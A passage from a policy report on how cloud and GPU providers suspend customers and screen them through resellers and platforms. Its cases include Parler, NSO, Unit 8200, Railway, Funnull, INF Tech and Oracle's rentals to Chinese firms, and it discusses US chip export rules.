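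A customer can also sue, but AWS's contract excludes lost profits and losses from downtime, and generally caps other liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. A startup that paid AWS $50,000 in that period couldn't recover much more than that, even if a mistaken suspension put it out of business.

### NSO Group and Parler

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, spyware that can copy messages from a phone and record calls. On July 18, 2021, Amnesty International published evidence that an infected phone had sent data through CloudFront, AWS's content-delivery service. *Amazon shuts down infrastructure linked to NSO Group following Pegasus project findings* (Cox, 2021) reported the next day that AWS had shut down the infrastructure and accounts involved.

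AWS said it "acted quickly" after learning of the activity, but The Wire reports that Amnesty had told AWS about its findings in May. AWS may have spent the following weeks checking the evidence, or it may have acted only when the story became public.

NSO denied wrongdoing and said its tools existed to prevent crime and terrorism, according to ITPro's *AWS shuts down NSO Group infrastructure*. NSO also used several other American cloud and hosting companies, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS kicks NSO Group from its infrastructure after hacking report*, so losing AWS didn't stop Pegasus from operating.

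AWS cut off Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, over what its users posted. Parler had been a customer since 2018. AWS says that in the weeks before supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, it repeatedly raised concerns about posts encouraging violence. Parler admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence. On January 9, AWS announced that it would suspend the account the following night because Parler had no effective process for complying with AWS's terms. Parler went offline and sued on January 11.

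Parler argued that its contract with AWS gave it 30 days to fix a breach. In the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein pointed to the next clause, which let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend. AWS could suspend for any breach, and Parler didn't deny being in breach. The judge also found almost no evidence for Parler's claim that AWS had conspired with Twitter. She noted that the First Amendment's free speech protections restrict governments, not private companies. This preliminary ruling came before the two sides had exchanged evidence, so it decided only that Parler was unlikely to win.

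AWS has since narrowed both its acceptable use policy and its customer agreement. The policy it applied to Parler banned content that was "otherwise objectionable," a phrase missing from the July 2021 version. Under the current customer agreement, AWS can suspend a customer for a breach only if the breach is "material." It can then terminate the agreement over that breach only if the customer can't fix it or hasn't done so within 30 days of the suspension. A company in Parler's position today would have a better chance of keeping its contract, but AWS could still take it offline overnight.

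Parler returned in February 2021 on other companies' servers. It then dropped its federal lawsuit and filed a new one in state court, according to The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*. After a further dispute over jurisdiction, a federal judge sent the case back to the county court, as The Chronicle's *Parler's Dispute With Amazon Headed Back to King County Superior Court* recounts. AWS had also stopped hosting WikiLeaks in December 2010, when the site was publishing leaked US diplomatic cables. A senator's staff had asked about the site, but AWS said it acted because WikiLeaks had broken its terms.

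### Sanctions on Nayara and the court's prosecutor

The EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on July 18, 2025. Within days, Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara said that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data without notice, and that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. The company went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by July 30, before the court ruled on whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend them.

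The case shows how sanctions in one place can affect a company in another. Nayara was an Indian customer of Microsoft, an American company which also does business in Europe and has to consider EU law. Microsoft restored service quickly, which suggests that the sanctions left it some choice, although it didn't publish its legal reasoning.

In February 2025, the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to a Swiss service. Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended services to the court, but acknowledged being in contact with the ICC during the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

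Both versions can be true, because one person can lose an account while the institution keeps its contract. Neither version makes clear whether Microsoft or the court disabled the account, or how much pressure Microsoft applied. Microsoft had less freedom here than AWS had with Parler, because Khan was on the SDN List.

### How Microsoft investigated the Israeli military

The most relevant case for AI computing involves Microsoft and Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had stored huge numbers of recorded Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud and that much of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft said it didn't read this customer's data.

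Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military. It said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. Nine days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft announced a second review with help from the law firm Covington & Burling.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, reported the first results on September 25. He said the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, and staff emails and messages, but hadn't accessed the customer's content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

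Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. It kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel and didn't end its whole relationship with the ministry. Smith cited Microsoft's policy against helping with mass surveillance of civilians. The AUP doesn't mention mass surveillance, and its closest general clause bans using the services "to violate the rights of others."

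A provider can sometimes enforce a rule about purpose without opening any files. The reporters said what the data was for, and Microsoft checked whether its records of storage, location, spending and correspondence fitted their account. This second review found what Microsoft's first had missed. Without the article, the records would have shown a military customer storing a lot of data and using AI, which is not obviously forbidden. The same method could work for a suspicious AI training run if an employee or journalist described it first.

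The cut-off also came late, and it couldn't stop the surveillance because Microsoft could withdraw only its own services. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands soon after the August article and, according to sources, planned to transfer it to AWS.

### Google Cloud's mistake with Railway

On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway, a company that hosts other people's applications. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) says Google suspended the account incorrectly and without warning, in an automated action that affected many accounts. Railway got its account back at 22:29 UTC, about 20 minutes after its monitoring first detected failures, but the outage lasted about eight hours.

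Lifting the suspension restored access to the account but didn't restart Railway's machines, disks or network connections. Railway's servers at AWS and in its own data centers kept running at first, but they relied on a system at Google to direct traffic. Once their saved routing information expired, nobody could reach them either.

InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) reports that Railway's 3 million users couldn't retrieve database backups during the outage. One customer moved to Azure. Google had given no public explanation when InfoQ published its article. Railway decided to keep Google only as a backup.

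Accounts differ on how quickly Google responded. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* quotes Railway's complaint that Google took nearly an hour to engage, but Railway's own timeline shows its Google account manager involved within minutes. Either way, a fast correction didn't prevent most of the damage. Even a one-day appeal would have been far too slow, so a warning or a human check before suspending an established customer would have helped Railway more than an appeal.

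### Should cloud companies decide?

*Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, presents both sides of the argument about Parler, though Goldman himself defends AWS. He argues that a host faces legal, commercial and reputational risks if it knows a customer's users are inciting violence and does nothing. He also blames Parler for depending on one supplier. Many human rights groups make a related moral argument that a company shouldn't sell services it knows are contributing to serious abuses, even if no court has ordered it to stop.

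His co-author, the lawyer Venkat Balasubramani, agrees that Parler's case was weak but thinks the contract worked unfairly, because it seemed to promise 30 days before termination and then allowed AWS to terminate immediately. He also doubts that AWS treats its customers consistently, since it can be very hard to get a host to remove obvious violations. He thinks publicity influenced the decision. The providers in the NSO and Israeli military cases also cut off service soon after a major news story. A customer that did equal harm without attracting press coverage might have kept its account.

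Critics worry most about how many alternatives a customer has after being cut off. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, said that AWS's decision had scared off other suppliers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*. Parler found new hosting within about a month, but a social network can run on ordinary servers, which many companies rent out. A customer that lost 10,000 linked GPUs in the middle of a training run would find them much harder to replace, especially during a shortage. Cutting off service could therefore be an unusually effective way to stop a dangerous AI developer, but it could also do unusual damage to a developer that had done nothing wrong.

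Governments also worry about depending on American companies that the US government can restrict. The Nayara and ICC cases strengthened demand for "sovereign clouds," which a country or region keeps under its own legal and operational control. In October 2025, the ICC confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German product. In April, Microsoft had promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise might not help an individual official under sanctions, and a European data center owned by an American company can still be subject to US law.

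The due process objection is strongest when a provider acts on its own judgment. It is weaker when the provider is stopping an attack in progress, because waiting would harm other people. A provider also can't give a sanctioned customer 30 more days if the law forbids it. In other cases, the provider could usually give reasons, have a different team review the decision and let the customer retrieve its data, while keeping the right to refuse business. If the provider suspects a GPU customer of training a dangerous model, it might have to withhold the model's weights until the review is over, because the customer could take them to another provider.

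### What transparency reports count

Amazon, Microsoft and Google regularly report how many subpoenas, search warrants and other government requests for customer data they receive, and how often they hand data over. These reports generally don't show how many cloud accounts each company suspended under its acceptable use policy, which rules it applied, or how many suspensions it reversed.

The Digital Services Act goes further for content, requiring all but small hosting companies to publish yearly figures on the material they restrict in the EU. A decision like the one against Parler should fall under this duty, but a suspension over sanctions or unpaid bills probably wouldn't. Even a complete count would put a deleted phishing page and the loss of a whole company's servers in the same total unless the provider reported them separately.

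Figures would be more useful if they separated blocked resources from closed accounts, and cut-offs for security violations from those required by sanctions and those the provider chose to make on human rights grounds. They should also include the share of cut-offs that began with automated tools, the share later reversed by the provider, and the median time to reversal. Providers could publish these totals without naming customers or revealing their detection rules. For now, the public learns about individual cut-offs mainly when a customer sues, a journalist investigates or an outage affects millions of people.

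## Resellers, marketplaces and platforms between the provider and the user

Many people who use a cloud provider's machines have no account with that provider. They buy from a reseller, hire a company to run their systems, or use a website that rents GPUs in its own name. The provider can suspend the account it knows about, but that account may belong to an intermediary with hundreds of other customers.

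### Four kinds of intermediary

An authorized reseller sells a cloud's services with the provider's permission, usually with local billing and support. A managed service provider also runs the customer's systems, so its engineers regularly log in to the machines. A marketplace seller offers software through a cloud's online store, which buyers run on their existing cloud accounts. Peer-to-peer marketplaces, where people rent out their own GPUs, are a different business. A platform rents machines on its own cloud account and runs customers' jobs on them, often without telling customers which cloud it uses.

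| Intermediary | Who signs a contract with the user | Who collects identity data | Who sees usage | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized reseller | The reseller, and often the cloud provider too | Mostly the reseller, which passes some of it on | The provider, and usually the reseller | Either |
| Managed service provider | The managed service provider | The managed service provider | It sees what the systems do, while the cloud provider sees machines and traffic | Either, though users may share one cloud account |
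| Marketplace seller | The seller for the software, and the cloud provider for the machines | The cloud provider | The cloud provider, with the seller seeing use of its software | The seller can end the license, and the provider can close the account |
| Platform | The platform | The platform | The platform sees each job, while the cloud provider sees one large customer | The platform, since the provider may be able to act only against the platform's machines |

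A marketplace seller weakens screening the least, because the user is still a direct customer of the cloud provider, whereas a platform can hide its users from the provider completely.

### How the three largest clouds work with resellers

Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud all have programs for authorized resellers. In Microsoft's Cloud Solution Provider program, the reseller sets the price, sends the bill and provides support. Some resellers buy directly from Microsoft, and others buy through a distributor. Microsoft checks that a company applying to join is a real business and that the applicant works there.

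To create a customer's account, the reseller enters the company's name, address and contact person. The customer must also accept Microsoft's customer agreement, but the reseller can confirm acceptance on the customer's behalf. Microsoft therefore has a contract with the end customer and a name on file, but both may depend on what the reseller entered.

An AWS reseller can pay the bill for an account the customer controls, or it can hold the account itself and sign its own contract with the customer. AWS relies more on what the reseller tells it when the reseller holds the account. Google Cloud resellers can create a separate billing subaccount for each customer. Google invoices the reseller but can still see how much each subaccount uses.

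The providers pass their acceptable use rules and trade restrictions on to resellers through these contracts. They normally let the provider inspect a reseller's records and expel it for a serious breach, but the three companies do not disclose how often they do either. Microsoft had resellers under contract in Russia, but OFAC found in 2023 that incomplete information about end customers had contributed to the company's sanctions violations.

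### Platforms that run other people's jobs

Hugging Face, Modal and Replicate let developers run AI models without managing a server. Hugging Face hosts a large public library of models and can run one on a rented GPU. Modal runs developers' own code. Replicate is best known for ready-made models, although customers can upload their own. All three have relied at least partly on GPUs from larger clouds.

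As of 2025, ordinary sign-up on these platforms required an email address or a login from a site such as GitHub, plus a payment method for anything beyond free use. It didn't require a passport, a company registration or a list of owners. Larger customers negotiate contracts and presumably disclose more about themselves.

The cloud provider sees the platform as one business customer that pays its bills and keeps many GPUs busy. If the platform runs 5,000 GPUs and a sanctioned laboratory uses 50 of them, the laboratory accounts for 1% of the activity, and the billing records don't distinguish it from the platform's other users. The platform knows which login started each job and may know which model the job used, so it could investigate much more easily than the cloud provider.

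Platforms also let users get around quotas, because a platform already has its own quota and divides it among them. The developer whom Google refused a small GPU for a text-to-speech model could probably have rented one from a platform the same day.

It is harder for the underlying cloud provider to cut off one of a platform's users than it is for the platform. The provider can forward a complaint about an IP address to the platform or block a single machine. Suspending the platform's whole account would stop every user's work, as it did for Railway's customers.

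### Shenzhen University and the AWS intermediaries

In August 2024, a Reuters investigation, republished by VOA as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, examined more than 50 tender documents that Chinese institutions had posted in public databases over the previous year. It found that at least 11 state-linked institutions had sought restricted American chips or AI models through the cloud. Four of them named AWS and went through Chinese intermediary companies.

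Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips for an unspecified project, according to a March 2024 document. The United States had banned the export of both chips to China. A company called Yunda Technology supplied the account. Neither the university nor Yunda answered Reuters' questions, and it is unclear from the coverage whether Yunda was an authorized AWS reseller.

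At the January 2026 price of $39.80 an hour for a server with eight H200s, $28,000 would rent one server for about 29 days. That is roughly what the startup in the earlier example rented, and training a frontier model would take thousands of times as much computing. Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* includes some larger requests.

| Institution | What it sought | Supplier | What happened |
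|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS account with A100s and H100s, 200,000 yuan | Yunda Technology | Tender document reports the purchase |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | AWS account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s, 85,000 yuan | Xiamen Hanwei Software Technology | AWS says the college used no restricted chips |
| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA | Overseas AWS account for Anthropic's Claude 3 model, 600,000 yuan | Not named | Tender document reports the purchase |
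| Zhejiang Lab | AWS computing, 184,000 yuan | Not named | The lab says it didn't go ahead |
| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens (units of text) for OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology | Procurement document names the supplier |
| University of Science and Technology of China, Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Hefei Advanced Computing Center | Cloud provider unknown |

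The Suzhou institute's request, for 4,000 GPUs, was by far the largest order that specified a quantity. The Commerce Department added the institute's parent university to the Entity List in May 2024, a month after a document showed that Hefei had won the tender. A check at signing would have found no listing, so only rescreening could have caught the change. The owner of the servers, however, may have had only Hefei's name to rescreen.

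Tender documents show what an institution asked for and sometimes who won the contract, but not what anyone ran. The Fujian college's document, for example, describes access to more than 4,000 A100s, but AWS said that most of the small tender was for skills training and that the cloud portion used no restricted chips. This reply also suggests that the intermediary hadn't hidden the usage, since AWS could find the account and see which machines it had used once a journalist asked. AWS either didn't know that a Chinese college was behind the account or had no reason to care.

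AWS said it complied with all applicable US laws, including trade laws. That was probably true, since renting out a chip wasn't an export. Microsoft didn't respond. OpenAI said it didn't support its own services in China and that Microsoft's policies governed the Azure version. Anthropic said it didn't allow customers in China to use Claude. According to VOA, Amazon had promoted Claude to Chinese audiences and had sales teams for Chinese clients. After Reuters contacted it, Amazon deleted several promotional posts and noted on dozens of Chinese-language posts that some services weren't available in its China regions.

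*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the Shenzhen case to argue for mandatory identity checks. It points out that the purchase came to light only because journalists searched procurement records. A private company that wanted the same chips wouldn't have published a tender, so the 11 institutions are probably a small and unrepresentative share of Chinese users. But an identity check wouldn't have stopped this purchase in 2024 unless the law or AWS's own policy had also forbidden it. The remote-access rule of November 2026 applies to "significant" amounts of computing, and a $28,000 account would probably fall below that level.

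### Funnull

Funnull Technology, a Philippines-based company, hid its customers much more thoroughly. It sold web hosting to criminals, many of whom ran "pig butchering" scams, in which a scammer befriends the victim online and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment site. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, Funnull bought IP addresses in bulk from major cloud companies around the world and resold them. American victims reported losing more than $200 million through these sites, an average of over $150,000 each, which implies about 1,300 victims.

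*Infrastructure Laundering*, a report by Silent Push, a security firm that had tracked Funnull for years, counts more than 1,200 IP addresses that Funnull rented from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. In December 2024, the two companies owned almost 40% of the addresses Funnull was using. Criminals value such addresses because blocking a whole cloud provider to keep scammers out would also block thousands of legitimate websites.

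Amazon and Microsoft took the addresses down, most within weeks and some within days, but Funnull acquired more. Silent Push thinks Funnull used "IP mules," people who open or obtain cloud accounts and rent addresses without saying who will use them. Each account would have looked like a separate small customer.

Outsiders could see a link between Funnull's customers in the internet's domain name system, which lets one domain name serve as an alias for another. Funnull made its customers' domain names aliases for a few of its own, which it pointed at the rented IP addresses. Anyone who looked up Funnull's names could therefore list those addresses. Silent Push concedes that if the accounts shared no payment or contact details, a cloud provider could have linked them only by knowing Funnull's names and watching for them.

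Amazon disputed much of the report. It said it had already been suspending the accounts, that Funnull had obtained them by fraud and never paid for them, and that the researchers hadn't reported their findings through its abuse channels. Zach Edwards of Silent Push told Krebs on Security (2025) that he was surprised Amazon had caught more than 1,200 cases without connecting them to the same company. He wanted large hosts to ban any buyer that sublets addresses to many criminal sites.

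If Amazon is right that Funnull never paid, Funnull was never its reseller in any contractual sense. Stricter terms for resellers would then have made no difference, though better fraud checks at sign-up might have. The Treasury describes bulk purchases from cloud companies worldwide, so Funnull may have been an ordinary paying customer at some of them.

In May 2025 the Treasury put Funnull and its administrator, Liu Lizhi, on the SDN List. From then on, a provider could in principle face a penalty for serving Funnull, even through a mule it didn't recognize. The FBI published technical details the same day to help companies find the accounts.

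Silent Push's *Post-Sanction Persistence* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the network was still using accounts at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare despite the sanctions. It had replaced nine stable alias names with more than 175 random ones and was trading under new brands. One of them, Bole CDN, claimed to have served 10,000 clients since 2015, although its domain was registered in March 2025. Silent Push sells tools for tracking such networks, so it has an interest in presenting them as a continuing danger, but the registration date is easy to check. A reseller program that checked the age of applicants' domains would have caught the false claim.

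### INF Tech and the servers in Jakarta

In the case of INF Tech, the Shanghai startup that used about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia, the intermediaries knew exactly who the customer was. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation from November 2025 that followed the chips through four companies:

1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in California.
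2. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 GPUs each, or 2,304 GPUs, to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million.
3. Indosat installed them in Jakarta by October 2025.
4. INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health, rented them over the internet.

Aivres, which sold the hardware, reportedly found INF Tech as a tenant first, and Indosat bought the servers once the rental contract was signed. Aivres therefore had a stake in the tenant being acceptable.

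According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, one-third of Aivres's parent belonged to Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government put on a trade blacklist in 2023. An ownership check would have revealed this stake, though it wouldn't by itself trigger the affiliates rule, which starts at 50% and remains suspended. Checks would also have shown that INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, leads an AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. Representatives of the university reportedly attended the negotiations, although only INF Tech signed the contract, so Indosat may have had reason to ask whether Fudan would use the machines too.

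None of this made the deal illegal. INF Tech, Indosat and Fudan weren't on the Entity List, and renting out the chips wasn't an export. INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received shipments. Indosat's chief executive said that American and Chinese customers were subject to the same regulation.

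Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two license requirements, added on November 19, 2026, that affect this chain. One applies to advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another arms-embargoed country. The other covers shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

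Indosat would now generally need a license for another 32 racks even if its tenant were Indonesian. INF Tech's absence from the Entity List would no longer settle whether its remote access requires a license, because that test depends on where a company or its parent is based. Whether Indosat needs a license to keep serving INF Tech on the existing machines depends on how the rule's terms, including its definition of "significant", apply to them.

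At the 40% utilization used earlier, and about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per GPU, the Jakarta servers could perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in three months. They would need about 18 months to reach the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10²⁶. Tan thinks 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. He also mentions a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in under three months.

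The new rule had effects within days. On November 27, Almira (2026) reported in *Nvidia Tahan Pengiriman Server Chip ke RI dan 3 Negara ASEAN* that Nvidia had asked manufacturers to hold server shipments to Indonesia and other Southeast Asian countries. The same day, Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said the government had prepared three measures in response, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026).

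### What a layer hides and what it can add

Screening failed or never applied in these cases, for different reasons. Funnull concealed the customer's identity, and no contract with an honest reseller would have revealed it. The intermediaries in the Reuters documents knew who their customers were, but AWS may never have learned this. Indosat knew its customer was Chinese, and the law allowed the deal.

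The middle problem results most directly from the layers. A reseller keeps its customer records to itself because the provider could use them to sell to the customers directly. Privacy law can also hinder sharing. European law restricts sending personal data abroad without safeguards, and Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. These rules don't stop a reseller from checking its customers, but they make it harder for an American provider or regulator to see the evidence.

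A reseller may also have little reason to screen customers carefully. Suppose it earns 5% on a $2 million GPU contract, or $100,000, and expulsion from the provider's program would cost it $1 million in future profit. Accepting a doubtful customer is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 10%. If the provider audits one contract in 50, that chance is only about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a strict clause may change little when audits are rare. The provider could audit large contracts far more often, or require a deposit that the reseller would lose if caught.

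A local reseller can also check things that a distant provider can't. It can read a company register in Indonesian, notice that an address belongs to an apartment block, visit the office and phone someone who knows the directors. A local employee could have read the Chinese and Cyrillic names that Microsoft's software missed. But Microsoft's staff in Russia used their local knowledge to hide customers. Local staff are most useful when they don't earn a commission on the sale they are checking.

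### Can a provider check customers it never meets?

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition made the industry's case against the 2024 US proposal, which would have required both providers and their resellers, including foreign ones, to identify customers. It noted that providers and resellers hold different data, and argued that forcing resellers to give their customer lists to a supplier would cause "significant commercial harm." It wanted the government to divide responsibilities more precisely along the supply chain.

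This is a good argument against making every company collect everything, but a weaker argument that the provider can do nothing. The provider writes the reseller's contract and can require the reseller to identify each customer and its ultimate parent, keep the evidence, produce it on request and cut off any customer that fails the check. Microsoft got a similar promise from G42, backed by financial penalties.

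The reseller can do this without giving up its customer list. It could report only that a customer's parent is not based in an arms-embargoed country and let an independent auditor inspect the documents. Large jobs are the easiest place to start, since the provider can see the number of GPUs even when it doesn't know the user. If one subaccount starts 2,000 linked GPUs, the provider can ask the reseller who is using it. Tan similarly suggests compliance audits when a renter exceeds a set amount of computing. A customer could still try to stay below that amount by splitting its order among several resellers.

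Platforms would need a different arrangement, because thousands of users share a platform's machines and the cloud provider can't attribute the work to any of them. The platform would have to add up each user's GPU time and apply the check itself. Some platforms might not count as resellers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted to exclude products on which users can't run software they choose. That would exclude a website that offers one fixed image generator, but probably not Modal, whose customers run their own code.

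The coalition also wanted the term to cover only resale that the provider has expressly authorized. A company like Funnull, which resold addresses from accounts it had obtained by fraud, would then have had no duties as a reseller. It would probably have ignored any such duties anyway, so the provider would still have to find the mules through its own fraud checks and abuse monitoring.

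## Customer screening at specialist GPU clouds and at hyperscalers

Neoclouds are much smaller than AWS or Microsoft, and they ask somewhat fewer questions of customers who rent by the hour with a card. The difference is much smaller for large contracts, and the biggest known rentals to Chinese companies involve Oracle, a hyperscaler.

### Large contracts and hourly rentals

A neocloud may earn most of its revenue from a few customers. CoreWeave earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft and 77% from its two largest customers combined, according to the prospectus for its 2025 stock market listing. In 2025 Nebius, an Amsterdam company, agreed to supply Microsoft with $17.4 billion of computing. Lambda also signed a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft that year. Crusoe is building data centers in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle uses to supply OpenAI.

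These neoclouds know who Microsoft is and that it can pay. But Microsoft can use the machines it rents to serve its own customers, and the neocloud may never learn who they are. In this part of the market, a neocloud relies on the hyperscaler to screen those customers.

Neoclouds borrow heavily to buy chips, so their lenders also take an interest in their customers. A&O Shearman notes that lenders want reliable long-term contracts and look closely at clauses that let a customer leave if the law changes. A lender therefore has a reason to ask whether a customer's parent company is in China, because new export rules may block the rental and end that customer's payments. It has much less reason to care what the customer does with the GPUs.

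Specialist GPU clouds such as Lambda and Nebius also rent single machines by the hour to people who sign up online with a card. At AWS and Azure, customers who sign up this way start with a GPU quota of zero. A company that sells little except GPUs can't easily do the same, since a new customer would have nothing to buy, so it has to rely more on the payment to screen customers.

*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) gives a late-November price of $7.19 an hour for one B300. An eight-GPU server at that price costs about $1,380 a day, so a neocloud that billed monthly could lose more than $41,000 on one stolen payment card. Requiring customers to pay in advance, as E2E Networks does, removes most of that risk.

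### How the firms compare

| Provider | How a new customer gets GPUs | Rule or check that stands out | Resellers, large customers and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Payment method and phone code, then a quota request | Customers warrant that they and their owners are on no restricted-party list | Chinese institutions have bought access through intermediaries |
| Microsoft Azure | Card and phone code, then a quota request | Resellers' customers must accept Microsoft's own agreement | Executives said G42 would not let Chinese companies train models with Microsoft's technology |
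| Google Cloud | Payment method, then often a quota request | Google may ask for a photo ID after suspicious activity | Google can see each reseller subaccount's usage |
| CoreWeave | Mostly through negotiated contracts | Customers may not hide their identity | Microsoft provided 62% of 2024 revenue |
| E2E Networks | Identity check, then a prepaid balance | Most Indian individuals give a national ID number | E2E asks whether the customer or its parent is registered in a country restricted by US export law |

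These rules are hard to rank by strictness. For example, E2E does more than AWS to check an individual's identity, but AWS asks for a broader promise about ownership.

The hyperscalers' clearest advantage is staff. CoreWeave had 881 employees at the end of 2024, while Microsoft had about 228,000. After its sanctions violations, Microsoft was able to set up a team that investigates customers in 16 languages. If CoreWeave had assigned 1% of its employees to compliance, it would have had nine people to cover all of it, including sanctions and export controls. But a company with a few very large customers needs fewer investigators than one with millions of small ones, and nine people could examine a short list quite thoroughly. A shortage of staff matters more at a small neocloud that takes card payments from all over the world.

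### Oracle, ByteDance and Tencent

ByteDance, TikTok's parent, has long been an important customer of Oracle. In June 2024, Oracle said in its annual report that a US ban on TikTok could hurt its revenue and profits if it couldn't find other uses for the computing capacity. The same month, The Information reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer. A 2026 forecast put the two companies' biggest cluster, in Southeast Asia, at the equivalent of about 250,000 B300 chips by the summer. The forecaster called the estimates rough. They convert different chip models into B300 equivalents, so the figure is not a count of physical chips.

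At 40% utilization, 250,000 B300s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five days. In the same forecast, China as a whole would acquire about 320,000 B300 equivalents during 2026 through imports, domestic production and smuggling, with a 90% chance that the total would fall between 150,000 and 600,000. If the central estimates are right, this one rented cluster would equal more than three-quarters of the chips China acquired that year.

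Oracle also agreed to rent 100,000 advanced chips to Tencent, according to ServerNews' Russian-language article *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026). ServerNews adds that ByteDance got access to 36,000 chips through Aolani Cloud, a much smaller company in Southeast Asia.

| Customer | Provider | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Oracle | About 250,000 B300 equivalents | Outside forecast for summer 2026 |
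| Tencent | Oracle | 100,000, model not given | Press report |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud | 36,000, model not given | Press report |
| Tencent | A Japanese neocloud | 15,000 B200s | Tan's article on cloud export controls |
| INF Tech | Indosat, in Indonesia | 2,304 Blackwell GPUs | Wall Street Journal investigation |

The Oracle cluster is roughly 100 times as large as INF Tech's in Jakarta, though the numbers aren't directly comparable because the chips differ and some of the machines may not have been running yet.

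Better identity checks wouldn't have changed any of this, because Oracle knew its customer was ByteDance and such rentals were generally legal until November 2026. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of companies that it says work with China's military, but that list mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and doesn't forbid American companies from renting servers to Tencent. Oracle also stood to earn a lot of revenue from these customers.

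### Nvidia's shorter list of buyers

In 2026, the strongest new pressure on neoclouds to turn away Chinese customers came from Nvidia and the companies that sell its chips. Nvidia supplies some buyers through server makers, which can act as authorized resellers of its GPUs, according to A&O Shearman. Either Nvidia or a reseller can therefore attach conditions to a sale.

In July, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had created a "white list" of approved buyers in Asia that excluded more than half of its previous customers there. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* says that the newspaper cited three people with knowledge of the matter and that the closer checks focused on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan.

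Nvidia's staff visited customers' data centers, verified contracts and interviewed end users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. These checks are much stronger than a sign-up form, because a shell company can produce a contract but would struggle to show an inspector a working data center and several real tenants. HostZealot's *Nvidia Halves Its List of Authorized Buyers in Asia* (2026), a blog post by a hosting company, says neoclouds were hit hardest and must pass a second, stricter review to return to the list.

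Nvidia acted under pressure from Washington. In March, US prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people over an alleged scheme to move about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips into China. On May 31, BIS clarified that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is based in China or Macau. The rule applies wherever the company itself is, so a seller that checked only the delivery address could easily break it.

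Prices in China suggest that the crackdown had some effect. In July a server with B300s sold there for about $1 million, nearly twice the US list price, according to The Next Web. By November, ServerNews reported a price of $2.8 million for a set of B300s that officially cost $600,000 elsewhere. Smugglers normally charge more when chips become harder to get. But prices also rise with demand, and Taiwan and Singapore were pursuing smugglers at the same time, so Nvidia's list can't explain the whole increase.

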